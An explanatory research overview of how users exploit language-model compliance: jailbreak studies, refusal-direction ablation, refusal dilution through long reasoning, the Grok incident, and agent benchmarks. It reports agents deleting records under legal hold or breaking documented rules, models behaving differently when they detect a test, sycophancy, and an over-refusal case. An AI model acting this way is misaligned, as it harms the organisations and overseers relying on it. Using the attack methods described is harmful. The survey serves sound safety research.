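# How users exploit language model compliance with burdensome or contrived requests

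## What are burdensome and contrived requests?

A language model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers requests written in ordinary language. Many assistants can also work as agents, using tools such as a file system or a web browser over many steps. Providers, the companies that develop these models, train them to do what people ask. An assistant's usefulness comes mostly from this compliance, but people can also exploit it. Burdensome requests put pressure on an assistant through their size, while contrived requests invent a situation in which breaking a rule seems like the decent thing to do.

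A burdensome request puts pressure on the assistant through its length, repetition, number of conditions or impossibility, whatever its subject. For example, a user might ask for ten thousand different lines about the sea, each numbered by hand without a script. The subject is harmless, but the list may be too long to produce. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model typically has a fixed maximum number of tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word, for a single request. If the list would exceed that limit, the assistant has to stop short, split the work or return something other than what the user asked for.

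A contrived request sets up an artificial situation to make breaking a rule look like the right answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A user could make up a story about a balloonist who will crash unless the assistant provides tomorrow's forecast, solely to make refusing look cruel. A request can also be both contrived and burdensome, as when the user attaches forty conditions to the story.

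The subject has no established name, and its evidence comes from several fields. Computer scientists have covered part of it by studying jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give what its provider trained it to refuse), mostly with harmful requests. Researchers who build tests for agents have looked at tasks that nobody can finish within the rules. Others have studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to please the user, and providers have published policies on which uses they forbid. The studies use different models and define failure differently, so applying a result from one field to another requires justification.

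### Three users behind similar requests

When a long, odd and insistent request leads an assistant to break a rule, the user may have intended that result. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. The user keeps changing the request until the model stops refusing. Even this need not be malicious, since providers authorise testers to do the same thing, called red-teaming, to find and fix faults. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization".

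Other users provoke a violation without meaning to. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three office tasks that no one could complete within the rules. One task was to bring a store of records back under its size limit. Deleting everything that the operating manual marked as clearable still left the store too large, and the agent could reach the limit only by deleting records under a legal hold, which the organisation had to preserve. A manager might routinely give such an instruction without knowing about the hold. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test from the same laboratory at the Korean internet company NAVER, has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each, the researchers contrived a conflict between a rule and an everyday assignment from a well-meaning user who has no authority to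 waive that rule.

A user who is only demanding, like the one who asks for ten thousand lines about the sea, breaks no rule. The assistant doesn't either, whether it writes all the lines, writes some of them or explains that it cannot. An automatic block would not prove otherwise, since Anthropic states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. The policy does ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A single tedious request hardly fits that description, but an endless stream of them, sent only to torment the model, might, though the clause sets no threshold.

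A single message is often not enough to tell these people apart. The demand for ten thousand lines could come from someone curious, someone with a badly planned spreadsheet, or someone who hopes that length will make the model less likely to refuse, an effect researchers have measured. OpenAI instructs its models to assume positive intent where an instruction is ambiguous, which suits honest users but gives a determined rule-breaker some opportunity to exploit the model. Better evidence usually comes from beyond the request itself, such as what the user asks for next, how he responds to a refusal, and whether anyone authorised him to test the system.

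### Which rules a request can break

Some rules exist only as behaviour that a provider has trained into the model. Wei and colleagues use the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a safety-trained model has learned to avoid, such as helping with a crime or leaking personal information. Not every departure from trained behaviour counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. In its example, a user asks the assistant to roast him. The assistant does nothing wrong by complying, because the user has lifted the default against abuse for himself.

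OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant to contrived and burdensome requests, because an invented emergency is a false premise and a request for a list too long to write exceeds an assistant's limits.

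A usage policy, by contrast, is a contract that binds people. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, from users of its apps to businesses that build on its models. The policy and the model's trained refusals only partly overlap. As the policy is worded, a user may breach it by trying to jailbreak the model, even if the model refuses every time. The model may also decline a request that the policy allows, which is called over-refusal.

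Operators, the businesses and developers that build products on a model, add their own rules, which often forbid things that would be harmless elsewhere. OpenAI gives the examples of a shop's assistant that should not promote competitors and a mathematics tutor that should give a 14-year-old hints but not the solution. If a user talks the tutor into solving the problem, nobody is in danger, but the product has failed at its job. Anthropic wants Claude to follow restrictive or unusual operator instructions as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible, even if the operator doesn't state it, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt when the potential harm is greater.

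Finally, a rule can appear in the material an agent works with. Lee and colleagues define a constraint as a rule documented in the task and separate from the user's instruction. In their second job, the agent had to deploy a new software version, but deployment needed an approval token that the release manager had not issued. In another, a business partner wanted a customer list, but a privacy policy did not permit sharing some of those customers' information. The person giving the order has no authority to waive such a rule, because it protects someone else or is someone else's responsibility.

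### How an assistant learns to comply and to refuse

Providers build an assistant in stages, and compliance comes out of nearly all of them.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the provider adjusts the model to predict each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. The model learns grammar, facts and how many kinds of text tend to continue, such as line 413 following line 412, or rescue following peril in an adventure story. At this stage, the model does not reliably answer questions. It may continue a question with five more, as an exam paper would.

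Instruction tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests with good replies. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on inputs formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. After enough of these examples, the model tends to respond to a request by trying to fulfil it.

Reinforcement learning from preferences then refines the replies. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate scoring model learns to predict their choices. The provider adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Raters tend to like complete and cooperative answers, so the assistant becomes more compliant. Wei and colleagues note that this training also penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Some of the training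 signal can come from the model instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles during training, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In refusal training, the provider collects requests that the model should decline and rewards the model for declining them. This is not always a separate stage, because providers commonly use human preferences and AI feedback to teach safety as well. Almost everything in the model's training teaches it to comply, while a much narrower set of cases teaches it to refuse.

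These stages affect the two example requests differently. For the ten thousand lines, every stage favours continuing, and refusal training has little effect because the subject is harmless. Only the limit on length works against it. In the balloonist's story, training to take part in fiction favours giving the forecast, while training to respect an operator's restriction favours withholding it. The result probably depends on which set of training examples the request resembles more, and a user can influence that by writing the story carefully. This is an inference from how the training works, and no experiment has tested these two requests.

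### Two ways in which safety training fails

Wei and colleagues gave the best-known account of why refusals fail. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from spring 2023, on 32 harmful requests from the providers' own red-teaming and 317 more that GPT-4 generated. They classified each response as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. Attacks based on their two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming.

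The researchers called one explanation "competing objectives". A provider trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A request can force the model to choose between giving a forbidden answer and giving a reply that the rest of its training heavily penalises. In one control experiment, the researchers reversed the meaning of the instructions that accompanied the harmful requests, and the model stopped giving forbidden answers. This supports their view that instruction following, the trait that makes the assistant useful, had led the model to give those answers.

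Their other explanation was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training. The model can therefore handle kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse, and they wrote that it answers such input "without safety considerations". OpenAI similarly concedes that its training can never cover every context that appears in real use, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

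Contrived requests correspond only loosely to competing objectives, and burdensome ones to mismatched generalisation, because either kind of request can involve both problems. An invented emergency puts helpfulness in conflict with a rule, but it may also be a kind of scene that safety training never included. A request with two hundred conditions is unusual input, and it also gives the model many instructions to follow.

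Wei and colleagues argued that providers could not fix competing objectives by building larger models, because the fault lies in what the training rewards, and that scale could even worsen mismatched generalisation if abilities outgrow the safety data. Their success rates date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about any current model. They also scored only whether a reply was on topic, not whether it was accurate, and they tested only harmful requests, so their results don't cover burdensome but innocent ones.

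The explanation is still in use but remains unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific causes are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two failure types and reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation.

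### Sycophancy and prompt injection

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Training on human preferences can encourage it, since raters may favour answers that flatter them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not want it. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant", and Anthropic distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

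Sycophancy is a trait of the model, so complying with a burdensome or contrived request isn't necessarily sycophantic. An assistant asked to write ten thousand numbered lines is doing its job when it writes as many as it can. It would be sycophantic if it skipped from line 700 to line 800 and then agreed with a user who insisted that the numbering was perfect. A model that tends to agree with users will probably also give in sooner to someone who keeps pressing it to fulfill such a request.

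Burdensome and contrived requests come from the user, who has every right to give instructions, whereas prompt injections come from someone else. For example, a user might ask the assistant to summarise an article in which a stranger has planted a line telling the assistant to search the user's email and forward what it finds. The user never wanted this and may never have seen the line. Anthropic mentions both jailbreaking and prompt injection in its ban on bypassing guardrails, but the defences differ. A provider can train a model to give no authority to instructions inside documents and web pages, but this doesn't help when the user makes the unreasonable demand.

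Training of this kind can even do harm. Lee and colleagues point out that it teaches models to rank the user's instruction above the text of documents, but in their office tasks the documents held the legitimate safety rules, so ranking the user first meant breaking those rules. For Unfinished-Bench, they put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. Averaged over 12 openly available models, with no added pressure to finish the work, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when only the document contained it. Six of the models broke document rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six in about 6% or fewer. The runs in each pair differed only in where the rule appeared, so its position is the likely cause of the difference.

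## Who makes such requests, and how are they studied?

People who jailbreak models are the easiest to study because many of them publish what they do. Users who send an impossible request in good faith, or who are merely demanding, leave few public traces, so researchers have to look for them in private conversation logs. As a result, most of the evidence about motives concerns people who set out to make a model fail.

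### People who attack models for fun

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 such people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They first approached those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

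Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One man didn't get the fight scene he wanted between two fictional characters, Tom Bombadil and Drax, so he asked for a story in which they sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings. He found it much more entertaining than a fight. Others were worried about harm and wanted to show that a clever opponent could defeat the companies' safeguards. Some did the work for pay or hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the attention they got on social media.

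The attacks required ordinary language and patience but no programming. Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Participants borrowed freely from one another, and most kept no orderly record of what they had tried. The researchers' initial labels for the interview transcripts included fictional environments, urgency, escalation and prompt length, so both contrived scenarios and long prompts came up in the interviews.

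The study can't show how common each motive is. Its sample did not include people who keep their methods private. The participants denied wanting to do harm, but the researchers acknowledged that few people would confess illegal activity to an interviewer. The researchers mostly chose not to count how many participants held each view. They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews, to map the range of behaviour rather than its frequency. Curiosity is one reason people attack models, but it may not be the main reason among those who would refuse an interview.

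### What people shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied prompts rather than the people who wrote them. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Because these were prompts that people thought worth sharing, the percentage among ordinary requests to ChatGPT could be very different.

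Jailbreaking was mostly an amateur activity, though a small group persisted. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they appeared.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities". About 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that users copy and vary a prompt that works and soon drop one that doesn't.

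When the researchers compared the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests for role-play. A filter based only on a prompt's meaning would therefore have trouble telling contrived requests from harmless role-play. The collection is now mainly of historical interest, since nearly all the jailbreak prompts from the one website that recorded a target model were aimed at GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. By November 2023, an update to ChatGPT had already cut the success rate below 10% for about 71% of the prompts the researchers retested.

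### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X, so anyone who manipulates it has an audience. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

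Musk responded the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The Irish Times (2025) linked his remark to sycophancy, which it described as a problem AI companies were already struggling with.

xAI later gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) set out. Late on 7 July, the company had updated its code in a way that mistakenly gave Grok an outdated set of instructions. They told it not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.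 The update was live for 16 hours.

Musk's phrase therefore describes only part of what happened. Hostile users did exploit Grok's compliance, but xAI had made Grok more compliant the night before, and Engadget noted that in some cases it produced offensive replies without such prompting. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reported that Musk also blamed "a system prompt regression", a fault in the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it.

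xAI says that it identified the harmful lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. An outsider reading the posts could see who had goaded Grok but could not run that experiment. The explanation is still a company's account of its own failure, and it places the fault in a few lines of text and not in how xAI trained the model.

### How often do people abuse chatbots?

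Unlike the neo-Nazi accounts, which wanted something from Grok, many people are simply rude to chatbots. Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026), an article about Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models, repeats an estimate that between 10 and 50 percent of human interactions with conversational agents are abusive. It credits a researcher at Missouri State University but doesn't name the person or cite a study. The researcher is probably Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist there whom Emerj interviewed for *Calling Siri Names?* about the misuse of AI agents. Without a study, readers can't check what the estimate counts as abuse or which agents it covers, so it is best treated as an expert's guess.

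Researchers who read actual conversations have produced narrower figures, mostly for chatbots much simpler than today's. Antonella De Angeli, then at Manchester University, found that 11% of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky were pornographic, as Tysome reported in *Times Higher Education*. New Statesman (2021) reported that about 5% of interactions with Amazon's Alexa could be classed as abusive. Abusive messages, swearing and sex talk together made up around 30% of inputs to Mitsuku, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, according to Experience Magazine's *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* (2020).

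The way researchers choose conversations can change the measured rate of abuse several-fold. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) cites earlier research in which 5% to 30% of user utterances were abusive. In its own data from three systems, annotators gave an abusive label 20.4% of the time. For two of the systems, however, the researchers selected many of the conversations for offensive keywords, to get enough examples to train abuse detectors. One of these two, a competitor in Amazon's Alexa contest, had a rate of 27.2%, more than five times the figure that New Statesman gave for Alexa. For the third system, an assistant that sold carbon offsets, they annotated everything users had written, and the rate was 6.7%. That assistant also had a different purpose and no female voice or name, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

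Recent figures on AI assistants come from industry. The company Searchable analysed 8 million messages between users and Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026, and found that 33% of users in the United States swear at or insult their chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. The data are the company's own and come from people who opted in, who may not resemble other users. In a survey by the German industry association Bitkom, only 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had ever insulted a chatbot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. People may forget or hide such behaviour in a survey, and Searchable also counted swearing, which need not be aimed at the chatbot.

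These percentages also have different denominators. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages, and 33 of those people swear in just one message. Then 33% of users have sworn, but only 33 of the 5,000 messages (0.66%) contain swearing. Searchable's data show a similar contrast, with about 19 derogatory words in every 10,000.

Searchable also found that chatbots had fixed the problem by the end of the conversation for 31% of complaints that included swearing, compared with 41% of plain corrections. People probably swear more when the fault is hard to fix, so this difference alone doesn't show that swearing makes an assistant less helpful.

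None of these studies counted burdensome or contrived requests. Cursing at a wrong answer isn't asking the assistant to break a rule, and a user who makes up a story about a stranded balloonist may be polite. How often users send burdensome or contrived requests remains unknown.

### Reading logs

Conversation logs are the natural source for studying these requests because they record what people do when no researcher has given them a task. Burdensome requests should be fairly easy to find, since a program can measure length, count repeated messages and detect a demand for ten thousand lines. Contrived requests are harder to identify because the user's intent is often unclear from the words alone.

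Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that keyword spotting flags people who swear out of frustration or for emphasis but misses subtler abuse. They showed their annotators the earlier turns of each conversation because context can reverse how a reader judges a remark.

Access is also difficult because providers hold the full logs, and outside researchers usually depend on volunteers, public posts or a company willing to share. Cercas Curry and colleagues could release data from only two of their three systems, for privacy reasons. Logs also record only how an assistant responded to the request it received. If it breaks a rule after a request with two hundred conditions, researchers need an experiment to find out whether it would have done the same after a request with two.

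### Human testers over many turns

In an experiment, researchers send the requests themselves and can change one thing at a time. Shen and colleagues asked six models 390 forbidden questions, combining each with 55 jailbreak prompts and repeating each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt, and on some subjects, such as political lobbying, the models gave forbidden answers more often that way. Without this comparison, the researchers would have credited the jailbreaks with answers that the models also give without them.

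Human testers can adapt their requests after a refusal, which fixed prompts can't do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and up to 30 minutes to obtain each of 240 harmful outputs from models with added defences. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer then checked any apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried, and another reviewer checked the result. A language model then screened the outputs that reviewers had approved. The human testers succeeded far more often than six automated attacks did.

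This design imitates a persistent user better than a list of prepared prompts does. It is good at revealing weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would find them. Most of the testers had already worked on at least three leading models before their release, and all were native English speakers with university degrees. Li and colleagues also caution that the success rates of people and programs aren't directly comparable. The people could hold a conversation over many turns, several of them might try the same task, and the checks ran in a different order. The study tested only requests for harmful material, so it doesn't estimate how often a user could get the answer from an AI mathematics tutor by persisting.

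### Simulated users and automated auditing

Human testers are expensive, so researchers also have one language model play the user. In a simulated-user study, the researcher gives this model a goal and a manner, such as getting a refund and refusing to take no for an answer, and has it talk to the assistant being tested. The researcher can send the same simulated customer to twenty assistants, or make him calm in half of the conversations and angry in the other half. Researchers can then isolate the effect of a trait such as persistence, which they can't do with conversation logs.

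A model trained to be agreeable may imitate an angry user poorly. It may accept a refusal sooner than a real person would, or express anger in unusually tidy paragraphs. A simulation can show how an assistant responds to the behaviour the researcher specified, but researchers need to compare it with real conversations before they use it to predict what customers will do.

In automated auditing, a researcher names a rule or a kind of misconduct, and an auditing model invents situations, holds the conversations and tries again when an approach fails. Another model usually grades the results. This method can cover far more situations than people could write by hand, including odd combinations of conditions that nobody would think to try. It is less useful as a guarantee of safety, because the auditor makes a limited number of attempts and may have the same blind spots as the model it examines.

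### When a model recognises a test

In staged studies, a model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, and ordinary logs mostly avoid it. In a test of the balloonist's story, an assistant might withhold the forecast because the scene looks like a test of rule-following, although it would give in to a real customer. This would make it look more reliable than it is. It might instead provide the forecast because nobody is in the air and nothing seems to be at stake, which would make it look less reliable than it is.

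If a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, the researcher knows that it noticed, but not whether noticing changed what it did. A model can also react to signs of artificiality without mentioning them. A better check is to run the same task in two versions that differ only in those signs, for example with obviously invented company records in one and realistic records in the other. If the rate of violations differs between the versions, the signs affect the model's behaviour. The office tests by Lee and colleagues also use invented organisations, so the same question applies to them.

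This check is unusually difficult with contrived requests because their artificiality is itself under study. If a researcher makes the balloonist's emergency more believable, the request looks less like a test but also becomes less contrived, and either change could explain a difference in the assistant's behaviour.

Models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar attacks. In a March 2026 pilot, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT frequently refused requests containing widely known jailbreak phrases, while other approaches still worked. Training or a filter against known phrases could produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that the model detected it was being tested. However, a study that uses old, well-known prompts can make a current model look safer than it is.

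### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Users can try again after a refusal, so a low success rate per attempt may still leave a considerable risk. Suppose that a certain request gets an assistant to break a rule 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.998 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

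1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

About 1,500 attempts would bring it to 95%. By the same arithmetic, if 500 independent attempts produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. Studies that run each request once, or five times as Shen and colleagues did, provide little evidence about failures this rare in any single request.

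Real attempts are not independent. People learn from refusals and change their approach, which can raise their chance of success. Within a conversation, the model's earlier replies are also part of its input, so a refusal or concession can influence later replies. But the provider may notice the pattern and close the account, or change the model before attempt 300.

Requests also differ in how well they work. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every request in a set has a 0.2% chance, or that one request in 500 always works and the other 499 never do. In the second case, a user who picks one request at random and sends it 500 times has a 0.2% chance of success, while a user who tries all 500 requests once each is certain to succeed. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up, and a real user's chance could be higher or lower.

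### How graders change the result

Every success rate also depends on who or what decides whether a rule was broken. A computer program works well for precise questions, such as whether the list about the sea has ten thousand different lines or whether an agent deleted a protected record, but it judges meaning badly. Hussain observed that in some answers ChatGPT apologised and then did what the user asked. A program that looks for an apology would count those answers as refusals.

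People understand such replies better, but they disagree with one another. Cercas Curry and colleagues recruited eight gender studies students to label messages and discussed difficult examples with them before the main work began. The students' agreement was 0.69 on whether a message was abusive and 0.46 on how severe it was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They differed even over common expressions of frustration such as "wtf". The researchers kept every student's labels instead of combining them into one label per message.

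Language models can grade thousands of replies cheaply, and their verdicts often match those of people. Hussain compared several graders on ChatGPT's answers to 110 requests about surveillance. Human review found that 73 of the answers (66.4%) gave substantive help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human verdict on 93.6% of the answers and GPT-5 on 84.5%. Agreement rose slightly for Claude, to 95.5%, and more for GPT-5, to 92.7%, when the grading instructions specified that a stated refusal followed by real help counts as help.

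A grader can agree with a human reviewer on most answers and still be biased. Under the less explicit instructions, Claude and the human reviewer disagreed on seven answers, and Claude counted six of those as substantive help when the reviewer did not. Claude's total was therefore 78 answers, which would put the rate at 70.9% instead of 66.4%. HarmBench, an automatic classifier that many jailbreak studies use, erred in the other direction and gave 61.5%. All three rates describe the same model's answers to the same requests. Claude had also helped write some of the requests, so Hussain used GPT-5 partly to check whether this had affected Claude's grading.

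Grader error matters most when violations are rare. If 20 of 500 attempts are true violations (4%), a grader that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 480 attempts, it adds about 14 false alarms. It then flags about 32 attempts in total, so the measured rate is about 6.5% instead of 4%, and nearly half of the flagged attempts are not violations. The same grader would flag about 3% of attempts by a model that never broke a rule.

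The same grader can also understate the rate. If the true rate were 80%, the measured rate would be 72.6%, because missed violations would far outnumber false alarms. With these error rates, the grader overstates true rates below about 23% and understates those above. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the result by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here, (0.0648 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) recovers the true 4%. The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new material as on the sample that people checked, which is doubtful when a study moves from short harmful questions to long, odd requests.

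False alarms are especially misleading in studies that ask whether an attacker ever succeeds. Over 500 attempts on a model that never breaks a rule, a grader with a 3% false-alarm rate would almost certainly flag at least one success. Li and colleagues used human reviewers and an automatic screen to reduce such errors. In a study of rare failures, people need to read the flagged cases before they are reported as violations.

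## Why do long and repetitive requests weaken refusals?

A long request can weaken a refusal because harmless text may crowd out the few words that would normally trigger it, or because many examples of compliance may set a pattern that the model continues. However, some models refuse just as reliably when the context (all the text that a model takes in at once) is long, and one model that researchers tested refused more often.

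### How a model represents refusal

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at each layer. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful requests tend to be in one part of that space and those for harmless requests in another, the line between the two groups' averages gives a direction along which researchers can measure and change the activations.

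Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models has a direction in its activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and at several token positions just after the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

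The projection of an input onto this direction measures how strongly the refusal signal is active. If h is the input's list of activations and r is the refusal direction, the projection is:

(h · r) ÷ |r|

Here h · r means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |r| is the length of r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two dimensions, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The refusal direction would be their difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new request with activations (4, 5) would have a projection of (4 × 3 + 5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 6.4. The harmful average projects to 7.8 and the harmless average to 2.8, so the new request would be closer to the harmful average.

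Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by changing the activations directly. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse more, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A chat user can influence a model's activations only through the text he sends.

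Later research found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and other work that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that those about safety and content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals about a model's limits. An assistant that declines to write ten thousand lines because the list is too long is stating a limit, so findings about harmful requests may not apply.

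### Refusal dilution

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) first drew four commercial reasoning models into very long, harmless reasoning, then got harmful answers from each model to at least 94% of 100 test requests. They attribute this to "refusal dilution", in which the refusal signal weakens as harmless text makes up more of the context.

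The dilution idea depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model spread its attention evenly and that 40 words in a request revealed its harmful purpose. Those words would get 10% of the attention in a 400-word input, but only 0.2% in a 20,000-word one. Real attention is uneven, and a model can focus on a few important words in a very long text, so measurements are needed to test whether this possible dilution actually happens.

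Zhao and colleagues made those measurements mainly on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They first confirmed that it had a working refusal direction. Removing the direction raised the model's answer rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the answer rate on harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

They then had the model produce one long stretch of harmless reasoning and cut material from the middle to make shorter versions. The lengths ranged from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the projection onto the refusal direction fell for harmful requests, most of all in the later layers. It hardly changed for harmless requests, so the drop was not a general effect of length. A smaller test on GPT-OSS-20B, with up to 8,000 tokens, showed the same pattern less clearly.

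Next, the researchers compared how much attention the model paid to the harmful request and to the harmless material around it in the original prompt. The ratio of the first to the second fell about 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. Neither part of the prompt changed in length, so the ratio would have stayed the same if attention were spread evenly. The model must also have shifted its attention away from the harmful request, which is more than the toy example predicts.

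Finally, they tested the effect of disabling attention heads, the units within each layer that do this weighing. They picked out 60 heads whose relative attention to the harmful request fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling six of these weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads, and heads in earlier layers mattered more than those in later ones.

This experiment is good evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal. It is weaker evidence that their loss of attention causes the failures, because the researchers switched the heads off and did not test whether restoring their attention during long reasoning would bring refusals back. They also could not examine the internals of the commercial models, so dilution is an inferred explanation for the high success rates there.

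### Separating dilution from length

Adding neutral text to an unsafe passage both lengthens the input and dilutes the unsafe content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested these effects separately on 15 classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. The researchers first placed a short unsafe passage among neutral text from Wikipedia and increased the total from 256 words to 32,768. The average share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, so that nothing diluted it, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore reduced detection by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 51 for length and dilution together.

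Chen and colleagues also tried restoring attention to the unsafe passage. Strengthening it in selected heads of six classifiers raised detection by up to 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads did not help. Showing the classifiers only the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, but showing them an equally short piece of the filler lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the unsafe words stayed in. These classifiers only label text, and an assistant might fail differently.

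Tests suggest that most assistants still respond safely when a harmful request is simply buried in a lot of unrelated text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful requests, word for word, into long book extracts and gave them to 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the filler, no model fulfilled any request. With 64,000 tokens of context, of which a 20-token request makes up only about 0.03%, an average of 95% of responses were still safe. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, at 55%.

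The results count a response as safe whether the model refused the harmful request or overlooked it, so some of those safe responses may have been oversights. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b comparable harmless tasks in the same format, it completed 95% of them without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

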